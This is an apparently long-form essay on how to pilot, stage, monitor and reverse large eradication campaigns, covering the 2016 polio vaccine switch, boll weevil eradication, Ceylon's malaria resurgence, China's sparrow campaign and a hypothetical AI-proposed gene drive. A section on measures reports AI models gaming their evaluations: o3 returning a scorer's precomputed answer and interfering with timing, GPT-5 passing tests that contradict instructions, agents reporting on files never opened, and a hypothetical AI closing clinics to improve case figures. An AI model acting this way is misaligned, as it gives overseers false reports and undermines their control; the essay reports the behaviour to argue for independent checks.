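Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened viruses, and until 2016 the standard version had one for each of the three types of polio. Vaccinated children can pass these viruses on. Where few people are immune, a vaccine virus may spread long enough to regain the ability to paralyse, and then cause outbreaks much as wild polio does. Nobody had found wild type 2 polio since 1999, but Hampton, Maufras du Châtellier and colleagues (2017) report in *Considerations for the Full Global Withdrawal of Oral Polio Vaccine* that the type 2 vaccine virus caused more than 94% of the cases in such outbreaks between January 2006 and May 2016. The type 2 part of the vaccine now seemed to do more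 harm than good, so the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, decided to remove it.

The planners had a serious reason to want every country to switch at the same time. If Niger stopped using type 2 vaccine while Nigeria continued, children born in Niger afterwards would lack immunity, and vaccine virus from Nigeria could spread among them. Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*, explain that during a long, staggered withdrawal, dangerous viruses would keep emerging and spreading to other countries. The planners chose a season when polio spreads least in the tropics. As a precaution, they also asked countries to introduce at least one dose of injected vaccine, which protects against type 2 and can't start an outbreak.

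Every country had stopped using the old vaccine by 12 May. Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues called this a "monumental public health achievement". Shendale, Farrell and colleagues (2017) reported in *Financial Support to Eligible Countries for the Switch* that the 67 countries that received money for the change, $19.4 million in total, had all made it successfully.

These early reports measured whether clinics had changed vaccines. The change was meant to end type 2 polio, and for two years it seemed to be working, with outbreaks in only four countries. Then cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. By May 2024, type 2 outbreaks had paralysed over 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 in 15 countries from January 2010 to April 2016. That is about eight times as many a year. The Initiative spent more than $1.8 billion fighting the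 outbreaks. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which the Initiative commissioned, calls the switch a failure.

The comparison leaves out the direct cases that the switch prevented. The old vaccine also paralysed some 200 to 400 people a year without any outbreak, and the switch must have prevented the cases due to type 2. The outbreaks added about 360 cases a year, so unless type 2 had caused nearly all of the direct cases, the switch still left more children paralysed. Nobody can say exactly how many more, because every country switched at once and none stayed on the old vaccine to serve as a comparison, as the untreated villages did in Garki.

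Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame the response to outbreaks, which was too small, too late and often badly carried out. They also say the programme's leaders didn't recognize how serious the problem had become. Pakistan and Syria ended their early outbreaks quickly with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo didn't. The emergency vaccine contained live type 2 virus, so a weak campaign could start a new outbreak while failing to end the old one. Investigators have since identified 26 separate type 2 outbreak strains in Congo, 22 of which came from vaccine used inside the country.

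The programme went ahead before it was ready. It had planned a stockpile of 750 million doses of emergency vaccine but settled for 519 million, and it had only half of the injected vaccine it needed. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Annex 1* marks five of the eight prerequisites for the switch as not met. Evaluations soon after the switch had found most of the conditions satisfied. (The insurance worked where countries had it. The same document credits the injected vaccine with saving more than 50,000 children from paralysis.)

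None of this proves that switching everywhere at once was the mistake. If Nigeria and Congo had switched two years after everyone else, with the same teams and shortages, they would probably have had similar outbreaks. A staggered withdrawal would also have carried the risk the planners feared.

But acting everywhere at once made the other weaknesses more harmful. All the countries needed injected vaccine at the same time, so the shortage forced 20 of them to introduce it late. Waiting for more vaccine would have delayed 155 countries by a year, after most had already made plans, which probably made waiting harder. In a staged withdrawal, the programme could have held back the countries that weren't ready. It had already sorted countries by their risk of an outbreak, but it used that ranking to decide which countries should get money.

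Countries will eventually have to stop using the remaining oral vaccine. In 2017 Hampton and colleagues recommended stopping everywhere at once, for the same reason as in 2016. Molodecky and Sutter now advise considering withdrawal by region, with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific first, South-East Asia next, and the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa last. Most of Europe, India and Bangladesh stayed free of type 2 outbreaks after 2016 while the virus was spreading elsewhere, which is some evidence that lower-risk regions could safely stop first.

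As a test, though, that order has the same fault as the early DDT trials. Success in Europe would be almost no evidence of what would happen in Congo. Molodecky and Sutter's other main condition is more informative. They want the programme to show, before the next withdrawal, that it can end persistent outbreaks within six months. This would test the part of the plan that failed, in the places where it failed, without any country having to give up a vaccine.

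### The boll weevil, one region at a time

The campaign against the boll weevil is a good example of staged rollout. The weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, crossed from Mexico into Texas in about 1892 and spread through most of the American cotton belt within 30 years.

In 1971 officials and cotton growers began a trial to eradicate the boll weevil from southern Mississippi and neighbouring parts of Louisiana and Alabama. After two years the weevil had gone from most of the fields, but some of those closest to untreated land still had it. Supporters thought these weevils had flown in from outside. Critics replied that the trial had not shown that eradication was possible.

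The government paid for a second trial, from 1978 to 1980, in North Carolina and Virginia instead of starting a national campaign. The trial area was on the north-eastern edge of the cotton belt, so weevils could return from fewer directions. The trial succeeded, and the programme expanded through the rest of the Carolinas, Georgia, Florida and Alabama, and later across the other cotton states. Growers usually voted on whether to join and paid much of the cost.

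The programme began in an easier place, so its first success was weak evidence about Texas. Staging helped when it got there. In 1995 another pest, the beet armyworm, ruined much of the cotton in the Lower Rio Grande Valley during the first year of spraying. Many growers blamed the insecticide for killing the armyworm's natural enemies, and they voted to leave the programme. The damage was severe but confined to one region, while work continued in others. The valley rejoined about ten years later. Today the weevil survives in the United States only near the Mexican border in southern Texas. (That is elimination and not eradication, because the weevil still lives in Mexico.)

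Programme staff treated all the cotton in a region during the same season, but the regions joined one after another. A plan can therefore cover each area all at once and still add areas in stages, provided each area is large enough to prevent quick reinfestation.

### The case for acting at once

People who want to skip the pilot can make a serious argument:

1. People die while the pilot runs.
2. The tool may stop working before the main campaign begins.
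3. Some effects appear only at full scale, so a small trial can't test them.
4. Infection leaks in from untreated areas, so a small trial can fail even if the plan is good.
5. Therefore, it is better to act everywhere at once.

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, so a two-year delay to a plan that would end the disease would cause about 1.2 million more deaths. An overseer who orders a pilot should have to state this number. If the plan has only a 25% chance of success, the expected number falls to about 300,000. The overseer has to compare that with the deaths that would follow if the plan failed after taking money and staff from something better. The malaria programme's effect on smallpox eradication shows how much harm such a diversion can do. A pilot also needn't stop all other work. The malaria plan of 1956 began with mapping and numbering every house, and a trial could have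 run at the same time.

Supporters of malaria eradication made the argument about tools in 1955, when the tool was DDT. They were partly right, because farmers were using DDT regardless of what WHO did, and waiting gave resistance more time to spread. But spraying every house for years would also breed resistant mosquitoes. If a plan depends on a tool for five years and would fail if it started two years late, it would also fail if it ran two years over schedule, and large campaigns often run late. A pilot can also show how quickly resistance appears, as the village trial of pyrimethamine did within months.

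The claim about scale is correct for some effects. A trial in one district can't show whether factories will make enough vaccine for the whole world. However, a synchronized rollout reveals such problems only when every country has them. The polio programme ran short of vaccine because outbreaks were spreading in many countries at once, and a staged withdrawal would probably have revealed the shortage while it was smaller. Other effects depend less on scale than people expect. In Garki, spraying had about the same effect on mosquitoes in the main trial of 165 villages as in a preliminary village-scale trial.

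Leakage can spoil a pilot. After the first weevil trial, nobody could agree whether the insects at the edge had survived the treatment or come from outside. But researchers can plan for leakage. The Garki team surrounded its study villages with others that had the same treatment, then checked whether results were worse near unsprayed land and found that they weren't. People who moved about did carry more parasites, but not enough to explain why malaria persisted. Islands are another option, though Mauritius and Réunion show that an island can also be an easy place for a campaign to succeed. Where no area is large or isolated enough, as the polio planners believed in 2016, a committee can still test the parts of the plan separately.

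The history of malaria models suggests that an AI system should use simulations to design a pilot rather than to replace it, even if it could simulate every district in the world in the time it takes to hire a field team. At Kankiya, also in northern Nigeria, researchers compared an earlier model with field results in the late 1960s and found considerable discrepancies. The Garki team's model did better, but only after the researchers had fitted it to their field data. Molineaux and Gramiccia recommend using their model to compare strategies and to find out which missing facts would change the choice, but they warn against treating its results as exact predictions. An AI system could use a model this way to choose a pilot district where its plan is most likely to fail.

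Sometimes it is better to act everywhere at once than to run a pilot first. In the worked example, the pilot in a hard place is better than acting now unless the delay destroys more than about 78% of the gain. Most eradication campaigns take decades, so a delay of a year or two would destroy far less than that. But if an outbreak doubles every week, it will be 16 times as large after a four-week pilot. A committee facing such an outbreak might reasonably start everywhere if it can undo the measure. It can still compare districts as the results come in.

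### A staged pilot of an AI prescriber

An overseer can also use stages to test an AI system that makes decisions itself. Suppose a state is considering a pilot in which a company's AI system prescribes acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample.

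This is a sensible way to begin, because a doctor can stop the early mistakes and a wrong acne cream rarely does lasting harm. But a few hundred patients are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), or 0.6% if they find none in the first 500. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 5,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the first 500 will be harmed.

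The checks also shouldn't become lighter based on the number of patients alone. If doctors had to correct 15 of the first 100 prescriptions, they should check the 101st at least as closely as the 100th. The state and the company need to agree beforehand how many corrections would delay the next stage.

Acne is an easy test for an AI prescriber. Good results would support using the same system for more acne patients, and perhaps for other mild skin conditions. They would be weak evidence about drugs for depression or heart disease, where a wrong choice can kill and the patient may leave out the most important symptom. Before allowing the system to prescribe those drugs, the state would need a new pilot that includes difficult patients, with a doctor again approving every prescription. A major update to the model would also be a reason to return to closer checks, because the results from the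 first 500 patients came from the old version.

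## Detecting failure and keeping the ability to stop

Once a plan is under way, an overseer must be able to tell whether it is working. Eradication campaigns produce two kinds of figures that could help. Activity measures count what the workers do, such as houses sprayed or doses given, while outcome measures count what the campaign is meant to change, usually the number of infections.

Managers like activity measures because the figures arrive quickly and their own staff control them. But a campaign can do very well on these measures while it is failing. Vaccinators had reached more than 95% of people in Central Java while smallpox was still spreading there, and the 2016 switch in polio vaccines won early praise for getting clinics to make the change.

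An overseer still needs to measure activity, because an outcome alone doesn't show what went wrong. If malaria persists where sprayers missed half the houses, they should spray the other half. But if it persists where they reached nearly every house, as in Oaxaca, the plan itself is wrong and more spraying won't help.

### How a guide figure becomes a target

The malaria programme used an outcome measure for its most important decision, when to stop spraying. The measure was the number of known cases per 1,000 people a year. The expert committee had given 0.5 and later 0.1 as guide figures, but managers turned them into thresholds. Nájera and colleagues list two further indicators: health workers should test the blood of more than 10% of people in malarious areas each year, and fewer than 5% of the tests should be positive.

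The number of known cases depends on how hard people look for them. If a district tests 10% of its people and 0.4% of the tests are positive, it has 0.4 known cases per 1,000 people, too many for the stricter threshold. If it tests only 2% of its people and the same share are positive, then without any improvement in health, the figure falls to 0.08 and the district passes.

The 10% rule prevents this, but a manager can meet it by testing schoolchildren in town instead of feverish workers in forest camps. Even an honest manager might do this, because the schoolchildren are easier to reach. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Penalties make the problem worse, as when some smallpox workers didn't report real cases because they expected to be punished for letting the disease spread.

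### Ceylon, 1963 to 1969

Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, met the malaria thresholds by a huge margin and then had one of the worst resurgences of the programme. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* counts 20 epidemics there between 1868 and 1948, or one every four years on average. The worst, which killed about 80,000 people, followed a drought in 1934 that left pools of standing water where the main malaria mosquito could breed.

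Sri Lanka began spraying DDT in 1946 and covered all its malarious areas within about a year. According to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*, the country cut back spraying in 1954 because cases were falling, then quickly restored it when they rose. In 1958 it joined the eradication programme and resumed full spraying in the dry zone, where malaria was most common. A 1960 survey of a fifth of the country's infants found none with malaria. In 1963 the country had only 17 cases, 11 of them caught abroad.

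| Period | Reported malaria cases | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 91,990 | DDT spraying |
| 1958 | 1,037 | Eradication programme begins |
| 1963 | 17 | Spraying stops in most places |
| July–September 1967 | 800 | Outbreaks at a mining centre and a pilgrimage site |
| 1969 | 537,700 | Epidemic |
| 1975 | 400,700 | Another epidemic, with DDT resistance spreading |

In April 1963 the government stopped spraying everywhere except around jungle areas. This was reasonable given the figures, since Ceylon had about 11 million people and even the stricter threshold would have allowed roughly 1,100 cases a year. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* adds that officials wanted to prevent DDT resistance, which more years of spraying would have encouraged.

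The response to the resurgence is much harder to defend. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* reports that new cases appeared within months and that teams sprayed the affected areas again. But *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* reports that the government also disbanded many of its spraying teams, and that cases rose gradually from 1965. Nájera and colleagues say that the surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration, from 1963 to 1967. It also made no use of 30 years of knowledge about when epidemics tended to occur. Malariologists from other countries had been using Sri Lanka as a model for training.

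According to *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* (Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues, 2024), the epidemic began when malaria reached a gem-mining centre and the pilgrimage town of Kataragama, then spread to the rest of the malarious areas. Annualized, the 800 cases reported between July and September 1967 would give a national rate of about 0.3 per 1,000 people, still below the 0.5 that the expert committee had first suggested. Estimates of the epidemic's total size run from 500,000 to 1.5 million cases.

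Ceylon's cases rose from 17 to 537,700 in six years, which is about 15 doublings, or one every five months. If growth had been steady, cases would have taken more than three years to reach 0.5 per 1,000 people, and less than three more to reach half a million. A threshold based on the number of cases would therefore trigger a warning late. The three-year test for ending a campaign had a similar weakness in Ceylon, where three quiet years could be the gap between two epidemics.

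DDT resistance doesn't explain how the epidemic started, because the insecticide still worked in tests in 1967 and 1968. Officials first found resistance in 1969. Complacency is the most common explanation, but few records survive and the exact cause remains unclear. The epidemic was far less deadly than the one in 1934–35, with 58 reported deaths. Wisden and colleagues attribute this to the parasite responsible, *Plasmodium vivax*, which is less dangerous than the main African species. Sri Lanka was declared free of malaria in 2016.

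The country had reversed its mistake in 1954, probably because it still had the people and equipment. After 1963 it had fewer people and less equipment. A government that wants to be able to restart spraying has to keep paying some teams while they have almost nothing to do, which is difficult to justify in a budget.

### Choosing a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, for halting or reversing a plan. For Ceylon's decision to end spraying, a useful rule might have been to resume spraying in any district and its neighbours as soon as that district's locally caught cases doubled from one year to the next.

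Such a rule would produce some false alarms. A country that normally has six local cases a year will have 12 or more in about 2% of years by chance, and small districts will have misleading jumps more often. The rule should still be sensitive, because a false alarm would lead to a round of spraying in a few districts, while the missed alarm in Ceylon was followed by half a million cases.

A stopping rule can also end a campaign that is working. By July 1974 India had recorded about two-thirds more smallpox cases than in the whole of 1973, partly because of better searching. A rule that halted the campaign when cases rose by half would have ended it less than a year before India's last case. When a campaign is searching harder for cases, the rule should use a measure that searching doesn't inflate, such as the share of villages with smallpox in a random sample. Or, instead of an automatic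 halt, the rule could require a review within a month by outsiders with the power to stop the work.

### Lost immunity

Stopping a campaign doesn't always undo it. The loss of immunity that critics of malaria eradication warned about in 1955 is an example.

Where malaria is intense, young children are in the most danger, because older people have some immunity. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has 150 children under five. After eight years of successful spraying, nobody under eight has had malaria, and many adults have lost much of their immunity. If the money for spraying runs out and malaria returns, several hundred people may be in serious danger instead of 150, and they can gain immunity only by catching the disease.

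It is unclear how much harm this does, since the African trials had mixed results. Ceylon is a poor test, because its epidemic came from a parasite that rarely kills. Still, the objection applies to any plan that protects people only while someone keeps paying. The proposer should have to budget for protecting them if the plan ends early.

### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1958 China began a campaign to wipe out four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Farmers had complained that sparrows ate grain, and Mao Zedong, the country's leader, put the birds on the list. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected that sparrows also ate insects. Insects can make up 70% to 80% of a young sparrow's diet. Zhu pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds.

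People destroyed nests, shot birds and banged pots to keep sparrows from landing until they fell from exhaustion. Officials reported about two billion killed within two years. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) notes that researchers doubt that figure because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate. Mao called off the killing in March 1960 after scientists reported on the birds' diet. By then sparrows had almost disappeared from China, and the government reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union.

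The campaign overlapped with the Great Famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Frank, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how much the loss of sparrows contributed (*Campaigning for Extinction*, 2025). Nobody had counted the birds before the campaign, so the researchers used modern sightings, climate and soil to score how well each county suited sparrows. They compared harvests in high-scoring and low-scoring counties before and after 1958. Their harvest figures came from county histories compiled decades later, which were probably more reliable than the official statistics of the time.

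The two groups of counties had similar trends until 1958. Afterwards, a county that was one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Extending this to the whole country, Frank and colleagues estimate that killing sparrows destroyed about 27 million tonnes of grain, roughly a fifth of the crop losses during the famine. They attribute nearly two million deaths to the sparrow killing, about 6% of the famine's total.

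The estimate of crop losses is fairly convincing evidence that killing sparrows reduced harvests, but less convincing about the size of the reduction. Nobody measured the insects, so the link from fewer sparrows to more pests to smaller harvests is an inference. The national total also assumes that losses rose in proportion to the suitability score. The campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to transform the economy, and other policies of the time also damaged farming. Frank and colleagues accounted for several of these, including communal dining and steel production, and the pattern generally remained, though some results became less precise.

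The estimate of deaths is weaker. Counties with above-median suitability had about five more deaths per 1,000 people a year between 1958 and 1961. But when the researchers used the full suitability score instead of the median split, they couldn't distinguish the effect over those four years from zero. The increase was clearest in 1960 alone, and the total of two million deaths relies on estimates made with the full score. The state also took more grain from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, apparently because it expected their harvests to improve. Frank and colleagues think the loss of sparrows probably wouldn't have caused all these deaths without that policy.

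The government could have noticed the problem sooner if it had judged the campaign by honest harvest figures. In 1960 the vice premier Tan Zhenlin declared that sparrows were mostly gone and that crop yields were growing steadily, but rice and wheat production had fallen to about the level of 1951–52. The order to stop then took effect quickly, but harvests in the worst-affected counties didn't return to their earlier level until about 1964 or 1965.

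### What it is worth to keep a choice open

By killing the birds before studying them, China gave up what economists call quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974.

Suppose a province can kill its sparrows now or wait a year, and cannot bring them back once they are dead. Killing them now saves 10 units of grain in the first year, before insects have had time to multiply. There is a 50% chance that the birds do more harm than good, in which case killing them gains another 40 units in later years. Otherwise, killing them loses 30 units in later years. If the province waits, it gives up the first year's 10 units but can find out whether the birds do more harm than good.

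| Choice | Birds mostly harmful | Birds mostly useful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill them now | 50 | −20 | 15 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then kill them | 40 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait, study them, then decide | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Kill them now, with free replacements next year | 50 | 10 | 30 |

A planner who compares only the first two rows will kill the birds now, because 15 is more than 5. But if the province studies the birds during the year, waiting is worth 20, which makes it the better choice. The quasi-option value is the difference between 20 and 5, or 15 units.

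The last row shows why the ability to undo a measure is useful. If the province could replace the birds for free, it should act at once and learn from the result. The same is true if replacing them cost less than 20 units.

Inaction can be irreversible too, because people may die and tools may stop working during the delay. In the example, if killing the birds now saved more than 15 units in the first year instead of 10, it would be better than waiting, even though nobody could undo it. So an overseer shouldn't refuse a plan merely because it is irreversible.

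Waiting also does little good if nobody uses the time to learn. A committee that postpones a plan for a year without commissioning research has delayed any benefits and is no better able to judge the plan. When it postpones a plan, it should state what it expects to find out, by when, and which result would lead it to approve the plan.

### When AI models meet the measure and miss the purpose

AI systems have the same problem with measures that malaria managers had, and researchers have observed it more directly in AI systems. In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited faults in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. In one task, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned that as its own result and interfered with the timing.

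In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating those instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. That model is now old, and training may have reduced this behaviour in its successors. But a 2026 study of AI agents reviewing files found a similar failure, in which many agents delivered seemingly complete reports on files they had never opened.

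An AI system running a malaria programme could do the same without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a ministry asks it to reduce known cases per 1,000 people as cheaply as possible. Closing clinics that test blood would lower that number faster than spraying. The system might close them for seemingly good reasons, such as few positive tests in remote areas, and the figures would improve every month.

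An AI system that proposes a plan should not control the data used to judge it. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models reduced cheating to almost nothing, although it could also make the models worse at ordinary tasks. An overseer can similarly wait until a campaign has reported its results before choosing which villages to survey. Smallpox programmes in West and Central Africa checked vaccinators' records by sending evaluators to markets to look for vaccination scars.

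Such a check can be small. If a campaign claims to have sprayed 95% of houses and inspectors find that only 48 of 60 randomly chosen houses were sprayed, the true figure is probably between 68% and 89%. The AI system can still help analyse the results, but it shouldn't choose the houses, and the inspectors should send their results to the overseer first.

### What developers ask of their own models

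In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful about destructive actions when it works on its own. The reasoning, which is close to quasi-option value, is that pausing to ask a person is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider how reversible a possible harm would be, and it urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back.

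In September 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to cover agents that carry out long tasks. Under the revised version, agents should make harmful side effects easy to reverse where possible, for example by backing up files before reorganising them. An agent's authority must also have a time limit, after which the agent has to stop spending money or causing side effects.

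These are sensible rules, but an overseer can't rely on them to make a plan reversible. They state what the companies want, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. They also mostly cover the model's own actions. If a model writes a plan and a health ministry carries it out, the model may never take a destructive action, even if the plan is to kill every sparrow in the country.

The committee therefore has to ask whether each step of the plan can be reversed. The proposer should state how long it would take to stop, what harm would continue afterwards, and how much it would cost to restore the earlier situation. Spraying teams could practise during the pilot by stopping in one district and starting again. An irreversible step, such as killing the last sparrows in a province, should need a separate vote after the results of the earlier steps are known.

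## Reviewing an AI plan step by step: a gene drive against malaria

Suppose an AI system proposes to end malaria in Africa within eight years. Governments would release mosquitoes with a self-sustaining gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of a mosquito's offspring inherit, at several hundred sites south of the Sahara. The drive would spread until *Anopheles gambiae*, the continent's main malaria mosquito, had almost disappeared. The system estimates a 95% chance of success. A committee from the countries' health ministries, none of whose members could have written the plan, has to decide whether to approve it.

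### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito carries two copies of most genes and passes one to each offspring, so a new gene on one copy normally reaches half the offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome before the mosquito makes eggs or sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

Suppose that mosquitoes mate at random, and that the drive starts on 1% of the gene copies in a population, copies itself every time and does the mosquitoes no harm. A gene copy without the drive then stays that way only if its partner in the same mosquito also lacks the drive, so if a share *u* of the copies lack the drive in one generation, *u*² lack it in the next. The drive is on 28% of the copies after five generations, 72% after seven and more than 99% after nine, while an ordinary gene would still be at 1%. At ten generations a year, this takes less than a year.

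Releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes would delay this by only three or four generations. That could make the method very cheap, but it also means a committee can't limit a drive's effects just by limiting the size of the release.

The drive in the hypothetical plan disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two disrupted copies can't bite or lay eggs, while males stay fertile and spread the drive. As the drive becomes more common, fewer females are fertile, and the population collapses.

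### Results in cages

*A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this kind of drive in small cages. A later review, *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, reports that the drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations and that the caged populations collapsed. *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* describes a test in cages about 300 times larger, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together and behaved more as they do outdoors. Those populations disappeared within 245 to 311 days. The drive's frequency also rose and fell in a way the simulations hadn't predicted, perhaps because young and old mosquitoes rarely mated with each other.

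Earlier drives failed because mosquitoes became resistant. A drive targets a short stretch of DNA and can't copy itself where that stretch has changed. If the changed gene still works, mosquitoes carrying it keep breeding while the others become sterile. One drive reached 97% of the gene copies in a cage before resistant versions replaced it, according to *CRISPR technologies for the control and study of malaria-transmitting anopheline mosquitoes*. Researchers then chose the gene *doublesex* because its target stretch hardly varies among malaria mosquitoes, which suggests that most changes to it break the gene (*Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive*). In the small cages, changed copies appeared, but none seemed to be spreading.

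However, a cage experiment can't rule out rare resistance. If one mosquito in ten million carries a working resistant gene, an experiment with 10,000 mosquitoes has a 0.1% chance of including a carrier. A region with a billion mosquitoes would have about a hundred carriers, and the drive would give their descendants an enormous advantage.

Another kind of drive leaves the mosquitoes alive but stops them from transmitting malaria. In *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania*, Habtewold, Lwetoijera and colleagues (2025) tested modified mosquitoes against parasites from local patients. Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* explains that the mosquitoes make antimalarial molecules found in frogs and honeybees, and that all the work took place in a sealed laboratory. With this approach the parasite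 can become resistant too. To counter this, *Compound effector genes suppress malaria parasite infections in gene-drive population modification strains* describes mosquitoes that combine several antimalarial molecules and pass the drive to 95% to 100% of their offspring.

Some genetic methods are self-limiting, meaning they fade out unless people keep releasing mosquitoes. *A male-drive female-sterile system* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a genetic change that sterilizes every female that inherits it, while males pass it on to more than half of their offspring. Repeated releases eliminated caged populations. *Genetic engineering to fight malaria* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) reports that in Djibouti the company Oxitec has released males whose daughters die before they are old enough to bite. Self-limiting methods need money every year, as spraying does, but a government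 can end them by stopping the releases.

### Malaria and gene drives in 2026

Africa had 94% of the world's malaria cases and 95% of its malaria deaths in 2024. In October a WHO official in Kenya said the continent was off track for its targets, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026). Existing tools still help a great deal. WHO counts 25 countries introducing malaria vaccines, and 84% of the nets shipped to Africa in 2024 were newer, more effective types. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) also reports that funding in 2024 was $3.9 billion, against a target of $9.3 billion.

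Burkina Faso shows what these tools might achieve. Its reported malaria cases fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025 and its deaths by 44%, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The country had distributed some 15 million nets and extended vaccination to every district, and local health workers and families had destroyed more than 2.1 million mosquito breeding sites. The figures come from a charity that works on the programme, and the weather may explain part of a single year's improvement. The charity also reports that deaths among young children fell by almost 60%, but the counts it gives, from over 2,200 to around 1,300, amount to a fall of about 41%. The committee should compare the AI system's plan with a properly funded version of this work, because comparing it only with doing nothing would make it look better than it is.

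Burkina Faso was also where a research project on gene drives ended suddenly. Target Malaria, an international group funded partly by the Gates Foundation, had worked there since 2012. In July 2025 it got permits from the national biosafety and environmental agencies to release mosquitoes that produce mostly male offspring and have no gene drive. An ethics committee and the villages concerned also agreed. The team released the mosquitoes on 11 August. A week later the authorities told it to suspend all work, and on 22 August the government ended the project.

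Burkina Faso probably ended the project for political as well as scientific reasons. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* mentions a local coalition that had strongly criticised the release, while EWN's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the group running the project as the latest foreign-backed organisation to come under pressure from the military government. Officials sealed the laboratories and treated the released males with insecticide, according to GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*. They could do this because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. If the government had changed its mind six months after a self-sustaining drive was released, using insecticide in one village would probably have been too late to stop the spread.

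As of August 2026, nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa, and Target Malaria had no releases planned (Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*). Tanzanian researchers called the technology promising at a conference in June, and Equatorial Guinea is considering it with the University of California. In March, a team from that project made its first visit to the island of Annobón to collect mosquitoes (UC Davis Vector Genetics Lab's *Launching a New Field Site*).

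### Which assumptions would reverse the decision

The plan can end malaria only if *Anopheles gambiae* causes nearly all of the transmission. If each case leads to *R* new ones and the drive removes the species responsible for a share *s* of them, *R* × (1 − *s*) remain. Malaria dies out only if that number is below 1, so *s* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*, the same formula as for vaccination.

| New cases per case before the release | Share of transmission the species must cause |
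|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 80% |
| 20 | More than 95% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

Several mosquito species carry malaria in Africa, so many districts would probably fail this test. A drive that spreads only among *Anopheles gambiae* wouldn't affect *Anopheles stephensi*, which breeds in cities, resists many insecticides, and has invaded nine African countries.

The calculation also shows why the plan shouldn't replace nets and vaccines. Suppose each case in a district would lead to 20 more without any measures, and existing tools cut this to 4. If the target species causes 80% of transmission, removing it without the other tools would also leave 4 new cases per case. Doing both would leave 0.8, so malaria would die out. A government that cut its budget for nets because it expected the drive to end malaria could therefore make the drive fail.

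The committee can check the timetable in a few minutes. Infections take at least three years to die out after transmission stops, so transmission would have to stop across the continent by the end of year five. Target Malaria spent 13 years in Burkina Faso and never released a gene drive. Under the plan, gene drive mosquitoes would have to go from cages to the whole of Africa in less than half that time, with the consent of dozens of governments.

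The number of conditions the plan depends on alone makes 95% confidence in it unbelievable. These conditions would include that the target species causes enough of the transmission, that no resistance spreads and that every government agrees. With just five independent conditions, the system would need to be about 99% sure of each to be 95% sure of all five. At 80% each, the chance that all five hold is 33%.

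### Who knows the districts, and who will react

The workers who found breeding sites in Burkina Faso could tell the committee which pools last through the dry season. They could also help collect mosquitoes so a laboratory could identify the species in each district. If the AI system doesn't have these data, it should ask for them before it gives a probability.

Even knowing whether a village will consent may not be enough to predict whether a project can go ahead. In 2025 Burkina Faso's government stopped Target Malaria's project there, although the villages had agreed to it. Jonathan Kayondo, who leads Target Malaria's work in Uganda, called the decision surprising because the team had gone through all the approvals. An AI system that had read every permit might also have failed to predict the decision, which a journalist in the capital, Ouagadougou, might have found less surprising.

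The committee should ask for a numerical forecast of these reactions. For example, the system could estimate the chance that a host government will suspend the work within a year, how many households will stop using nets, and how common resistant genes will be after 20 mosquito generations. It should also estimate how much other species will increase once *Anopheles gambiae* is gone. A 95% chance of success is inconsistent with a 30% chance that one essential country will pull out.

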